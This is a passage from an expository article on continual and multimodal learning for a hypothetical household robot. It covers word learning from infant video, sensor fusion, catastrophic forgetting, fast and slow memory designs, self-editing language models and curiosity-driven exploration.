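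Lin and colleagues also ran the 2024 model on DevBench, an older test that uses pictures from experiments on children. It averaged 34.7%, below the 37.5% expected from guessing, although it scored slightly above chance on the two vocabulary parts (59.2% against 50%, and 27.7% against 25%). The comparison is a little harsh because DevBench may include words absent from the model's training data. Still, the evidence suggests that such models learn names for familiar things in a familiar home, which could be enough for a robot to fetch the family's kettle but not to recognise one in a shop.

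Replacing single frames with moving clips may not be enough. Shi, Cai and Stefanov (2025), in *Do Blind Spots Matter for Word-Referent Mapping?*, trained networks on clips of about two seconds from the same SAYCam child. A simple classifier named objects with 58.8% accuracy from the output of a standard video network and 72.8% from that of an image network of the same type.

### What the same footage teaches without words

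Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, obtained much stronger results from BabyView by leaving out speech. They count 868 hours from 34 children in the release they used. Their network, BabyZWM, receives one whole frame and a random 10% of the patches from a frame 0.15 to 0.45 seconds later, then fills in the rest of the later frame. The first frame shows what everything looks like, so the few later patches are mainly useful for working out what has moved.

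After training, people can test what the network has learned by changing its input slightly. To find the outline of a cup, for example, a program takes one patch of the cup and places it a little to the left in the later frame. If the network has learned that objects move as a whole, it predicts that the rest of the cup moves left too, while the table stays still. The program compares this prediction with one made without the change, and the pixels that moved together form the cup. People can use similar comparisons to track a point from frame to frame or estimate depth from a pair of images taken side by side. These procedures don't need labelled examples, but people wrote each one.

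BabyZWM scored above 90% at judging which of two points is further away, and rivalled several systems trained with human labels at outlining objects. It also scored close to 100% on most parts of a new test of simple physics, such as what happens to a stacked object when a hand pulls away the one beneath. That test is fairly easy to pass, because the network is given the hand's final position and a prediction counts as correct if it resembles the true outcome more than it resembles the starting image.

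Training on 132 hours from one child gave similar results on most tasks, as did a single pass through that child's clips in order of age, with some shuffling within periods of up to a day. Hiding the patches evenly across both frames made the model substantially worse, so the prediction task mattered a great deal even when the video was the same.

These findings are compatible with those of Lin and colleagues. Two frames a third of a second apart nearly always show the same scene, so BabyZWM gets well-matched pairs without curation, but a sentence and a frame are often unrelated. Aw and colleagues say that their model does not address how named concepts develop, so it offers no evidence that words can be learned from the recordings. Infant video appears rich in information about space, objects and movement, but current methods extract very little about language from it.

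Better methods might extract more from the recordings. Lin and colleagues propose models that follow references over longer periods, use gaze and pointing to work out what people mean, or connect words with actions. These are still proposals. Head cameras also don't record some of the evidence children have, such as the weight of a cup or the reaction they get when they hand over the wrong thing. Children's success therefore doesn't prove that the recordings contain everything a machine would need.

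### Adding sound, touch and motion

None of these models takes raw audio or touch data as input. The word learners get speech as transcripts, and BabyZWM uses only images, although BabyView's home cameras also recorded rotation with a gyroscope. The household robot would have to combine all these signals, which arrive at different rates. A camera running at 25 frames a second takes a picture every 40 milliseconds, so the click of the kettle may begin and end between two frames. In those 40 milliseconds, a microphone sampling 16,000 times a second produces 640 values, and a touch sensor reporting 1,000 times a second produces 40.

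The usual solution is to cut each stream into short pieces, turn each piece into a list of numbers and attach its start time. This works only if the clocks agree, and a clock that runs fast by 0.005% gains more than four seconds a day. A small error may not matter for word learning. Vong and Lake found their imperfect timings good enough, because a child's view changes slowly. But a delay of a tenth of a second could pair a finger's slip off a door handle with the wrong movement.

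Sensor streams also have gaps. Speech is missing from about a fifth of BabyView and four fifths of Ego4D, and a dead microphone can produce the same signal as a quiet room. Engineers often prepare a network for this by blanking out one sense at random during training, so that it learns to work from the others. They also give it a separate signal that marks the sensor as missing.

Even when every sensor works, one can dominate the learning. Suppose a network uses both vision and touch to predict whether a cupboard door will open. If vision soon gives the right answer nine times out of ten, little error remains to correct the weights that handle touch. Those weights may still be poor when the lights go out and the network has to rely on touch. Something similar can happen with two cameras. Yan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *CE4L* that networks that learned a series of tasks from worn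 and external cameras tended to rely on features peculiar to one viewpoint. A good score from that viewpoint could then hide poor performance from the other.

Joint training can also damage a sense that worked well on its own. A simple classifier using Lin and colleagues' BabyView image network reached 52.9% accuracy on ImageNet before the network was trained to connect images with words. Contrastive training lowered this to 47.5%, and generative training to 29.0%. In a separate test on captioned images, with three-quarters of the captions wrong, generative training reduced accuracy from 71.9% to 4.5%, while the contrastive version stayed at 71.5%. The contrastive recipe interspersed joint training with training on images alone and text alone, which probably protected the image network. However, the generative recipe also used a learning rate 200 times higher, so the experiment cannot show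 how much of the damage came from the bad captions.

### Trusting each sensor according to its errors

When two sensors measure the same quantity, there is a well-established way to combine them. Suppose the robot's camera puts a door handle 50 cm away, with a typical error of 2 cm. The robot then touches the handle, and the sensors in its arm put it at 47 cm, with a typical error of 1 cm. If the two errors are independent, the best weighted average gives each estimate a weight in proportion to one over its variance, the square of its typical error:

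$$\hat{x} = \frac{x_1/\sigma_1^2 + x_2/\sigma_2^2}{1/\sigma_1^2 + 1/\sigma_2^2} = \frac{50/4 + 47/1}{1/4 + 1/1} = 47.6 \text{ cm}.$$

The arm gets 80% of the weight and the camera 20%. The variance of the combined estimate is $1/(1/4 + 1) = 0.8$, so its typical error is about 0.9 cm, slightly better than the arm alone. A plain average would give 48.5 cm with a typical error of 1.1 cm, which is worse than using the arm alone. In the dark, the camera's typical error might rise to 10 cm, and its weight would drop to about 1%.

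The formula fails if the stated errors are wrong. Suppose someone knocks the camera, so that it reads 80 cm but its stated error is still 2 cm. The combined estimate becomes 53.6 cm, and the formula still gives an error of 0.9 cm. A well-designed program would first compare the two readings. They differ by 33 cm, while the stated errors imply a typical difference of about 2.2 cm, so the program would stop combining them until it had found the fault.

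Shared errors are harder to spot. If the camera is mounted on the arm, for instance, a bent arm could spoil both the touch and camera readings. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the 80–20 weighting has a variance of 1.12, which is worse than touch alone, and the best weight for the camera is zero.

Engineers can measure these errors in a laboratory, but a robot that learns for years would have to keep re-estimating them. A network can do this by predicting a variance $\sigma^2$ along with each estimate $\hat{x}$ and training on the error

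$$\frac{(x-\hat{x})^2}{2\sigma^2} + \frac{1}{2}\ln \sigma^2 ,$$

where $x$ is the true value. Claiming to be very accurate makes the first term large whenever the estimate is wrong, and claiming to be very inaccurate makes the second term large. The total is lowest, on average, when the claimed variance equals the actual average squared error. The robot can get a good substitute for the true distance by reaching out and touching the handle. It has no comparably simple check on whether a sentence it overheard was about the kettle.

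## Learning new things without losing old ones

A robot that learns for years has to store this year's skills in the same network that holds last year's. Suppose it has learned to open a sticking cupboard by pulling hard, and the family then buys a fridge with a delicate door. Practicing on the fridge changes weights that the robot also uses for the cupboard, so after a week it may pull too gently to open the cupboard. Researchers call this kind of abrupt loss catastrophic forgetting. They first saw it in tiny networks more than 35 years ago, and Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* describes it as just as inevitable in large language models.

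### Forgetting in a network with one weight

Suppose a network has a single weight, $w$, and its error on task A is $(w-1)^2$. Training on A brings $w$ to 1. If the error on task B is $(w+1)^2$, then training only on B moves $w$ to −1 and raises the error on A from 0 to 4. Nothing counteracts this change, because the error on B doesn't measure how well the network does A.

One remedy is to add a penalty of strength $k$ for leaving the old value. The program then minimises

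$$(w+1)^2 + k\,(w-1)^2 .$$

The slope of this expression is zero when $2(w+1) + 2k(w-1) = 0$, which gives

$$w = \frac{k-1}{k+1} .$$

| Penalty strength $k$ | Final weight | Error on A | Error on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 4 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 2.25 |
| 9 | 0.8 | 0.04 | 3.24 |

A strong penalty protects task A but prevents the network from learning task B, while a weak one lets it learn B but forget A. With one weight, no penalty strength allows the network to do both tasks well, because they conflict.

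Larger networks can often learn a new task without losing an old one. Suppose a network has two weights, where task A requires $w_1 = 1$ and doesn't use $w_2$, while task B requires $w_1 + w_2 = 0$. Starting from (1, 0), plain training on B moves both weights equally and stops at (0.5, −0.5), which damages performance on A. With a penalty on changing $w_1$ alone, training ends at (1, −1), and both tasks work perfectly. Elastic weight consolidation, a method from 2017, uses this idea. It estimates how much each weight matters to the old tasks and penalises changes to the important ones.

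### Networks that stop learning

A network can also gradually lose the ability to learn new tasks, even while it remembers old ones. *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2023) demonstrated this loss of plasticity by turning two standard image collections, the handwritten digits of MNIST and the photographs of ImageNet, into sequences of tasks. The networks got worse at learning new examples as the sequence went on, across a wide range of network designs and optimizers. The group's 2024 paper brought the problem to much wider attention.

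One possible mechanism involves units that output zero whenever their input is negative. For example, a unit that computes $\max(0,\, x - 2)$ always outputs zero if it only receives values of $x$ between 0 and 1. A small change to its weights doesn't affect the error, so its gradient is zero and ordinary training can't revive it. If each new task leaves a few more units in this state, the network has fewer and fewer units that can still learn.

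Dohare and colleagues found that pulling all weights gently towards zero helped substantially, especially when combined with small random disturbances. This may work against the penalty in the last example, which pulls weights towards their old values. They also proposed continual backpropagation, which resets a small fraction of the less-used units after each example. It appeared to maintain plasticity indefinitely in their experiments. But a household robot using this method might reset a unit it needs only once a year, such as one that recognises Christmas trees.

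Researchers later looked for networks that don't need such resets. *Plastic Learning with Deep Fourier Features* (2024) gives theoretical and experimental evidence that deep networks made only of linear layers keep their plasticity. Such networks can represent only straight-line relationships, so they are of little use for vision. As a compromise, the paper proposes passing each signal through both a sine and a cosine. Where one curve is flat, the other is nearly straight, so some gradient always gets through. Researchers have not agreed on what causes plasticity loss. The papers cited in *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2026) attribute it variously to dormant units, the curvature of the error and a collapse in the spectrum of that curvature.

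### What the remedies cost

Replay, which mixes old examples into new training, has the same effect as the penalty in the one-weight network. If the program trains on $k$ examples of A for each example of B, it ends at $w = (k-1)/(k+1)$. In a real network, replay has the advantage of measuring the error on old examples, whereas a penalty relies on the assumption that the weights should still stay near their old values.

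But somebody has to store the examples and pay to train on them again. *Continual Instruction Tuning for LLM-based Management of Continuum Resources* (2026) describes a language model that turns requests for computing resources into settings, and rules out retraining on all past data because it would exceed the platform's budget. Instead the model may keep at most $m$ examples from each earlier stage, so at stage $k$ the store $\mathcal{M}_k$ satisfies

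$$|\mathcal{M}_k| \le m\,(k-1) .$$

If the system keeps 500 examples from each stage, the tenth stage replays up to 4,500. The store grows for as long as the system runs, unless the developers fix its size, in which case each old stage's share shrinks as new stages are added. Anyone adapting a large model that another company trained may not have its original training data. *CGaLore* (2026) makes this point about speech recognition, where the original training can involve hundreds of thousands of hours of recordings.

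Robots and other small devices have even less storage. *Hypnos* (2026), a system built for such devices, works in a setting close to the household robot's. The network sees each example once and must later tell apart everything it has learned without being told which task an example belongs to. One of its methods is latent replay, which stores the network's compact internal description of an image instead of the image itself. This saves a lot of space, but the descriptions become outdated if the layers that produced them change.

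Penalties don't require old data, but they do require storing two extra numbers per weight, its old value and an estimate of its importance. The network's weights also become harder to change as the number of protected tasks grows.

Small added modules avoid the conflict by leaving the old weights unchanged. The most popular kind, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), replaces a weight matrix $W$ with $W + BA$, where only the thin matrices $B$ and $A$ change. If $W$ has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains 16.8 million numbers, while a rank-16 module has 131,072, or 0.8% as many. The developers can keep a separate module for each task, but then the system has to choose which one to use. Yan and colleagues, whose tests with worn and external cameras are described above, propose a router for this. After each task, their program saves a statistical summary of the task's features. A new clip goes to the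 module whose summary fits it best, or to a mixture if several fit. Their method had the best overall results of those they tested. The results of replay, penalties and combinations of networks varied greatly between kinds of task, so a robot with many kinds of task can't simply rely on one of them.

Another option is to update only part of the network. In *Self-Consolidating Language Models* (2026), a model reads a passage, writes out which of its own layers to update, and then learns the passage in those layers. Reinforcement learning trains it to choose layers well by rewarding it for learning the new passage and penalizing it for forgetting earlier ones. Each update also changes the model that will choose the next layers, so the researchers have to train it on whole sequences of updates.

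### Google's fast and slow memories

A system can also store short-lived and lasting knowledge separately. In Titans, a design from Google Research (Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni, *Titans*, 2025), a small network, $\mathcal{M}$, keeps learning while the rest of the language model stays fixed. Attention, the mechanism by which a language model compares each token with the others in view, requires computation that grows with the square of the text's length. Titans therefore restricts attention to a short stretch of text and stores older material in the weights of $\mathcal{M}$.

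The memory works like a dictionary. The model turns each token $x_t$ into a key $k_t$ and a value $v_t$, and the memory should return the value when it receives the key. Its error is

$$\ell = \lVert \mathcal{M}_{t-1}(k_t) - v_t \rVert^2 .$$

Behrouz and colleagues call the gradient of this error "surprise", because it is large when the memory's answer is far off. The update has two parts:

$$S_t = \eta_t S_{t-1} - \theta_t \nabla \ell , \qquad \mathcal{M}_t = (1-\alpha_t)\,\mathcal{M}_{t-1} + S_t .$$

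Here $\theta_t$ sets how strongly new surprise changes the memory, $\eta_t$ sets how much past surprise carries over, and $\alpha_t$ sets how much old content fades. The model computes all three from the current token.

Suppose the memory has one weight, currently 0, and receives a key of 1 with a value of 1. The gradient is −2, so with $\theta = 0.1$ and no fading, the weight rises to 0.2. If $\eta = 0.5$, the next token adds another 0.1 even if the memory already predicts it perfectly. The update carries over because the moments after a surprising event are often worth storing too. Setting $\alpha$ to 1 would erase the memory's earlier contents, which may be sensible when the subject changes.

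In one version of Titans, the model reads a text in segments. For each segment, it queries the memory, places the answer in front of the segment, applies attention to both, and writes the result back into the memory. Behrouz and colleagues report good accuracy on texts of more than 2 million tokens, but their largest model had only 760 million weights. *Titans Revisited* (2025), an independent reimplementation, found the results hard to reproduce because the original paper came without code and left several design choices open.

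Even if Titans works as reported, it isn't lifelong learning. A follow-up, *ATLAS* (2025), notes that typically no learning carries over once the memory is cleared, so it uses the term "test time memorization". A robot could run for months without clearing the memory, but then a small network designed to forget gradually would have to hold everything.

Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025), in *Nested Learning*, take up this gap. They compare today's language models to people with anterograde amnesia, who keep their old memories but can't form lasting new ones. In their account an ordinary model has just two speeds. Attention adapts to every token, and the blocks that store knowledge never change after training. They propose a chain of blocks with speeds in between. Block $\ell$ collects its corrections and applies them only every $C^{(\ell)}$ steps:

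$$\theta^{(\ell)}_{i+1} = \theta^{(\ell)}_i - \begin{cases} \displaystyle\sum_{t=i-C^{(\ell)}}^{i} \eta_t\, g_t & \text{if } i \text{ is a multiple of } C^{(\ell)} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $\theta^{(\ell)}$ now stands for the block's weights, $g_t$ for the gradient at step $t$ and $\eta_t$ for the learning rate. Imagine three blocks that update every 16, 256 and 4,096 tokens. By the time the slowest has changed once, the fastest has changed 256 times. An odd remark at breakfast shifts the fast block straight away, but in the slow block it is a tiny part of one large sum.

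If new material overwrites something in the fast block, a slower block may still hold it. In some versions, training also sets the starting state of the fast blocks through the slowest level, so forgotten knowledge can be recovered. This is a plausible reason to expect slower forgetting, but forgetting can still happen because the slowest block is a single set of weights, and enough training on task B will pull it away from task A, just as in the one-weight network. Google's team combined the chain with a module that learns its own update rule and named the system Hope. They call its results promising on tasks that include learning a new language and recognising new categories, but these are the developers' own tests.

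### Language models that update their own weights

A simple test of any such scheme is to write facts into a model one after another and see which remain. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) ran this test in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, using 20 invented facts and Qwen3, an openly available model, mostly in a version with 4 billion weights. One fact was that Zorvathine is a metal that melts when cooled below −10 °C. They wrote each new fact into weights that the earlier facts had already changed.

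The researchers then asked questions that had not appeared in training, such as whether a Zorvathine vessel would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen. The grader accepted only the right conclusion, so reciting the melting rule earned no credit. The table shows accuracy on the first 19 facts after the model had learned the twentieth. In distillation, a teacher copy of the model has the fact in its prompt, and the student learns to match the teacher's word probabilities without having the fact in its own prompt.

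| How the model learned each fact | Correct answers about earlier facts (%) |
|---|---|
| The same statement repeated in two formats | 1 |
| Distillation on the teacher's answers | 13 |
| Distillation on the student's own answers | 27 or 31, depending on the error measure |
| 24 varied examples of the fact | 46 |

Surprisingly, varied training helped a model retain a fact mainly when it was used for the facts learned afterwards. In a further experiment, O'Neill and colleagues trained a model on one fact and then on ten more, using either repeated statements or varied examples for each part. When the ten later facts used repeated statements, the model answered 8% to 9% of questions about the original fact correctly. When they used varied examples, it answered 44% to 48% correctly. How the model had learned the original fact made no clear difference.

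That is discouraging for a machine that learns from a raw stream, which is very repetitive. But the experiment used small models and text rather than video, so the result may not carry over. Making successive LoRA updates point in different directions didn't clearly help either. Accuracy on the harder questions was 46.7% with this constraint and 44.4% without it.

The model kept traces of some facts that it could no longer use to answer questions. For the facts on which it failed every question after repeated-statement training, the program measured the probability the model assigned to the original sentence. Typically, 69% of the increase from learning the fact remained. Better retrieval might therefore recover some of what now counts as forgotten.

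Weight edits without ordinary training are a more radical approach. The model that edited itself in The Rio Times' account is the subject of Fan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*. The program blocked gradients, so the model had to read its own internal signals, decide what was going wrong and write code to change the numbers. One tool replaced a matrix $W$ with

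$$W - \alpha\, u u^\top W ,$$

which weakens by a fraction $\alpha$ whatever the matrix writes along a direction $u$. With $\alpha = 0.5$, that part of the signal is half as strong.

At least part of the gain of 6.6 percentage points came from a reduction in repetition. The unedited model sometimes repeated itself until it ran out of space, in one case writing the same sentence 549 times, and the edited model did so less often. The model withdrew its edit in five of the first eight sessions, and two of the remaining edits brought statistically significant gains. It also repaired a copy of itself in which the researchers had overwritten eight rows of one matrix with noise, raising the copy's score on 200 maths problems from zero to 33%. These results concern the repair of existing abilities, so they leave open whether a model could keep adding knowledge this way without losing any.

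There is stronger evidence that repeated conventional training produces large gains in new skills. *Continual-ARC* (2026), a benchmark that follows a system through a long sequence of tasks, includes a method that retrains a student model on a teacher's demonstrations. In the version with one user, the student solved 47 to 52 of 100 unseen tasks, compared with 13 to 26 without training. The 177 rounds of training took 263 hours of processor time on data-centre chips and cost $1,182, plus $71 for the teacher's labels. A company could easily afford this, at under $8 a round, but the training needs far more computing hardware than a robot could carry.

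### Weights, notes and long contexts

A system can often avoid these problems by leaving its weights unchanged and using an external memory or a long context, which keeps earlier text or images in the model's input. In O'Neill and colleagues' study, the original model scored 91% when the fact was in its prompt. Storing the fact in the weights scored much lower, even allowing for the more lenient grading of the prompt test.

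In *Continual Learning for 6-DoF Grasp Synthesis via Experience and Demonstrations* (2026), a robotic grasping system adapts to new kinds of objects by adding entries to a memory. Its success rate rose from 94.6% to 98.1%, while retraining a large network on 100 labels per category raised that network's rate only from 92.9% to 93.5% and took an hour each time. After the memory-based system learned ten categories in sequence, its success rate on any earlier category had dropped by at most 2.4 percentage points. The base system could already grasp well, so this is evidence about refining a skill rather than acquiring one.

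Written notes are also easier to inspect. *Training-Free Continual Learning for Multimodal Forecasting via Prompt Evolution* (2026) stores what a forecasting system has learned as text guidance, so a person can see what the system has forgotten by checking which rules were deleted. When one update repaired the forecasts for search trends but slightly worsened those for commodities and currencies, the researchers used the new guidance only for search trends.

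However, external memory can also suffer from interference. *Living Context Graphs* (2026) tested a system that answers questions about company databases and saves definitions learned from verified answers. These definitions raised its accuracy on 146 unseen questions from 13.7% to 36.3%. Without a check on which definitions to save, accuracy reached only 19.9%, even though the memory held more. After the system also learned from those 146 questions, it answered 261 of the 353 earlier questions correctly, down from 269.

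Collecting experience may also improve an agent's performance very little. In *Does a Self-Learning Migration Agent Learn?* (2026), an agent that converts Oracle databases to PostgreSQL stored 311 experiences, but its score for agreement with reference solutions rose only from 0.141 to 0.155. Until the sixth of seven checkpoints, its memory contained no verified successes, only examples of what not to do.

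Opinion is divided on whether such methods will be enough. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI told readers that "all we need to do is keep scaling systems" to get something indistinguishable from human learning. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz makes a different argument, that language models could transform the world even if they never learned continually. Transformer sets both against researchers who want new algorithms or entirely new kinds of model, and against the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who considers the missing ability a major bottleneck. Lambert's claim is about what larger models will be able to do. Mowshowitz's could be true even if Patel is right about the bottleneck. (Predictions of when someone will solve the problem also vary widely.)

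Whether the household robot can learn something without changing its weights probably depends on what it has to learn. It can store "Lift the cupboard door slightly before pulling" as a note. The faint change in pressure that means a finger is about to slip is much harder to put into words, and a stored recording of it helps only if the network can already tell it from other recordings. Video also fills long contexts quickly. The longest contexts mentioned in Transformer hold about 2 million tokens. If each image takes 256 tokens, one image a second would fill that in 2 hours and 10 minutes. Notes and recent recordings can therefore handle much of the robot's learning, but it will still need to change its weights when it meets sensations unlike any it knows.

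### What companies retrain in practice

Most systems in daily use that keep learning do so in scheduled batches. *Look Before You Launch* (2026) describes a clear example, a program that predicts how fast a training job will run on different hardware. Each night it trains again on a 30-day window of records, which covers roughly 750,000 attempted jobs, and keeps the most recent day out of training to use as a test. Each run saves a numbered, read-only version of the model, and the live service then switches to it. Old versions remain available only for a limited time.

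This program largely avoids catastrophic forgetting because it retrains each night on the whole 30-day window, and its owners consider anything older dispensable. A robot couldn't discard its older experience like this, because it might need in December something it last used the previous winter.

Cursor updates its coding model as often as every five hours, which is unusually frequent for a language model. Providers normally update their models centrally every few weeks or months, according to *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026). For machines that act in the physical world, *Physical AI* (2026) recommends a similar cycle in which developers collect records of successes and failures, update the model offline, check that old skills still work, and only then release it. The checks matter because an update that improves one skill can damage another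 without anyone noticing.

Factories have a strong reason to retrain their models because conditions keep changing. *Autonomous Model Lifecycle Management for Digital Twin-Based Manufacturing Control* (2026) lists new batches of plastic with a different viscosity, worn tools and seasonal humidity as examples. It argues for automatic retraining, with a quality threshold that each new model must pass and a fixed control rule to fall back on. Human approval, however, can be slow. *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction* (2026) reports that correcting a model in a regulated plant can take weeks or months. Its alternative lets a quality engineer mark a flagged image as normal or defective. This immediately changes the stored examples that the inspection system compares new products with, but leaves the model's weights unchanged.

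According to unconfirmed figures, a Bosch study covered 25 product configurations over five years and found that cost-related indicators fell by more than 40%. If the figures hold up, they show that continual learning can reduce costs in a narrow industrial setting, but they wouldn't prove that the system still handled its earliest products well. *InCLAD* (2026), a benchmark for factory inspection systems that learn continually, warns that errors can build up if nobody monitors changes in production, and calls for human validation and regular audits on recent data.

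## Choosing what to attend to, practise and attempt

In the factories described above, engineers decide what each model retrains on. The household robot would have to decide for itself. On an ordinary afternoon it could practise on the cupboard, watch someone cook or face the television, and it has time for only one of these. Researchers usually handle the choice with an intrinsic reward, which they add to any reward from outside:

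$$r_t = r_t^{\text{e}} + \beta\, r_t^{\text{i}} .$$

Here $r_t^{\text{e}}$ is the outside reward, such as a point for fetching a cup, $r_t^{\text{i}}$ is the intrinsic reward, and $\beta$ is the weight on the intrinsic reward. When nobody has given the robot a task, the first term is zero and the intrinsic reward alone determines what the robot does.

### Surprise, novelty and progress

The oldest kind of intrinsic reward is prediction error. If the world model predicts $\hat{x}$ and the camera records $x$, the reward is $\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert$ or its square, so the robot heads for whatever it predicts worst.

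A novelty reward instead favours the unfamiliar. The simplest version counts visits and gives a reward of $1/\sqrt{n}$ for the $n$th, so the reward for the tenth trip to the balcony is about a third of that for the first. Camera images never repeat exactly, so a program can't simply count them. Random network distillation solves this with two networks. One has fixed random weights and turns each image into a list of numbers, and the other learns to predict that list. The second network predicts well on images like those it has trained on, so a large error indicates that an image is new.

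The third approach, learning progress, rewards a fall in prediction error. It differs from the first most sharply in front of a television showing static. Let each pixel be white (1) or black (0) with equal probability, like a fair coin. If the model predicts the value $p$, its average squared error is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1-p)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}p^2 = \tfrac{1}{4} + \left(p-\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2 .$$

The best prediction for each pixel of static is 0.5, which leaves an error of 0.25 per pixel however long the robot watches. Suppose practice lowers the robot's error on the cupboard from 0.60 to 0.40 and then to 0.24. A robot rewarded for prediction error would then leave the cupboard for the static, where the error is still 0.25, and never go back. If the robot were instead rewarded for reducing its error, it would have received 0.20 and then 0.16 for the cupboard, and nothing for the static.

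Researchers call this the noisy-television problem, but running water or leaves outside a window could cause it too. Novelty rewards don't solve it either, because static practically never repeats itself. Even a screen with only 200 black-and-white pixels can show about $1.6 \times 10^{60}$ different pictures.

### Separating noise from things worth learning

In *Curiosity-Critic*, Bhaskara and Wang (2026) built this trap into a grid of 900 cells. Each cell in one half has its own fixed picture of 200 black and white pixels, and cells in the other half show new static at every visit. An agent starts at the edge of the noisy half and moves one cell at a time for 35,000 steps, while a world model learns to predict the picture in each cell. The table gives the model's final error on the fixed pictures. For comparison, guessing 0.5 for every pixel gives an error of $\sqrt{200 \times 0.25} = 7.07$.

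| What the agent earned a reward for | Final error on the fixed pictures |
|---|---|
| Nothing (random movement) | 2.35 |
| Prediction error | 7.11 |
| Novelty of the picture | 6.84 |
| Rarely visited cells | 5.59 |
| Novelty of the position | 2.22 |
| Fall in error after one update | 2.94 |
| Error above a learned baseline | 1.86 |

The agent rewarded for prediction error spent nearly all its time in the static, and its model learned essentially nothing about the fixed pictures. More surprisingly, the agent given the simple reward for reducing prediction error also did worse than one that moved at random.

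This happened because the program measured the fall in error on the same picture before and after an update. If a model predicts 0.5 for a pixel that turns out to be white (1), and the update moves its prediction to 0.6, its error on that pixel drops from 0.25 to 0.16 and the agent receives a reward of 0.09. But the next picture is unrelated to this one, and the average error on it has risen from 0.25 to 0.26. A reward for progress gives no reward for static only if the program's measure of progress excludes chance improvements like this one.

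Bhaskara and Wang started from a broader aim, which was to reward the fall in error over everything the agent had seen so far. Computing this directly would mean testing the model on its whole history at every step. The sum becomes much simpler if late rewards count as much as early ones. For example, if the error on one experience goes from 0.60 to 0.40, 0.24 and finally 0.05, the separate falls add up to 0.55, which is just the first error minus the last. The reward for an experience can therefore be

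$$r_t = e_t - \hat{e}_\infty ,$$

where $e_t$ is the current error and $\hat{e}_\infty$ estimates the error that will remain when training is over. A second network, the critic, learns this estimate from the errors left after each update. It has an easier job than the world model, because it only has to learn how hard a cell is to predict. By step 400 it had come within 5% of the true value for static, so the static soon paid almost nothing. In the last 5,000 steps the agent spent 71% of its time among the fixed pictures, compared with 43% for random movement.

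*Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) tested a related method on richer simulations. A second network estimates how large an error the previous version of the world model would have made, and the agent's reward is the difference between this estimate and the current error. In a three-room maze with a wall of random pixels, the agent reached an average of 1,434 of the 2,176 possible places, more than with any other method tested.

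The protection from noise came with weaker exploration in noise-free conditions. In a simulated driving task without noise, the method of Hou and colleagues covered 76.5% of the possible states, and four of the six methods compared with it covered more. The researchers then added an action that let the agent replace its view with noise. Coverage fell to 67.0% for their method and from 90.9% to 12.8% for one of the others. The next-best method under noise covered 61.0%, and with only five runs of each, that six-point difference could be due to chance.

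A robot can be rewarded repeatedly for progress without learning anything that lasts, even if it measures its progress accurately. Suppose someone keeps switching the television between the 90% white and 90% black static described earlier. A model adapted to one kind has an error of 0.73 on the other and can reduce it to 0.09, so the robot gets a new reward after every switch. Forgetting may have the same effect. A robot that loses its skill with the cupboard while practising on the fridge can be rewarded again for relearning that skill.

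### A controller for different ways of learning

A high intrinsic reward can send the robot to the cupboard, but the robot must still choose whether to pull the door, watch someone else open it or replay yesterday's attempts. In the architecture that Dupoux and colleagues sketch, a separate controller makes that choice.

Their System A learns by observing, and includes self-supervised learning and world models. System B learns by acting, through trial and error or planning. A gives B compact descriptions of what the sensors record, predictions of what an action will do, and intrinsic rewards. B moves the camera and the hands, which gives A better data than it would get by observing passively.

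System M, the controller, connects the two. It reads a small number of summary signals and opens or closes data routes, but never handles images or motor commands. Dupoux and colleagues divide the summary signals into three groups.

| Kind of signal | Their examples | What it might be for the household robot |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemic, about the learner's own knowledge | Prediction error, confidence, novelty, learning gain | Its error on the cupboard has stopped falling |
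| Species-specific, from built-in detectors | Direct gaze, looming objects, heights | Someone looks at it and holds up a cup |
| Somatic, from the body | Energy, pain, arousal | Its battery is low or a motor is overheating |

In response, M can select inputs, set targets or internal rewards, switch A and B between learning and ordinary use, and retrieve stored memories. For instance, when someone looks at the robot and opens the cupboard, M could send the camera images to A and save the episode. Once A predicts the movement well, M could let B try it. At night, M could disconnect the sensors and motors and replay the day's attempts in random order, so that the robot trains on shuffled data it collected itself.

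Dupoux and colleagues would fix M's rules before the robot begins to learn. M needs reliable error signals from A and B, while A and B need M to supply them with suitable data, so the three can't all start from nothing. Animals solve this problem by inheriting a nervous system that already favours some inputs and ways of learning. The inherited part can be very simple. For example, an infant's preference for faces amounts to a preference for a dark T shape on a light background.

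The researchers concede that a fixed M may seem extreme, since people pick up new ways of learning at school. They answer that fixed rules can still allow learning from instruction or from imagined events, if those rules send a teacher's words or a simulated attempt to A and B. This seems plausible, but a robot with a bad fixed rule would keep it for as long as it operates.

### Why a lifetime is one data point

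Somebody or something still has to find good rules for M. Dupoux and colleagues propose a search on two levels, modelled on evolution and individual development. Let $\phi$ be a set of numbers that specifies the robot at the start of its life, much as genes do for an animal. These numbers determine M and the first versions of the other two systems, $A_0$ and $B_0$. During the robot's life, A and B change $K$ times through contact with the environment, $E$, while M stays the same. If $U_M$ is the way of updating that M prescribes, each change is

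$$(A_{i+1}, B_{i+1}) = U_M(A_i, B_i, E) .$$

The outer level of the search compares whole lives. A loss $\mathcal{L}$, which people write, measures how badly each life went, and the search looks for the starting numbers that make it smallest:

$$\phi^{*} = \arg\min_{\phi}\ \mathcal{L}(A_0, \dots, A_K;\ B_0, \dots, B_K) .$$

One of the numbers in $\phi$ might be how many failed attempts M allows before it switches from acting to watching. Suppose a robot lives for a year with this number set to 5. A and B may learn from millions of images in that time, but the outer search gets only one score, at the end of the year. Testing whether 50 would be better means running a second robot for a year. That robot might score higher merely because its flat had easier cupboards, so the search has to repeat each setting many times.

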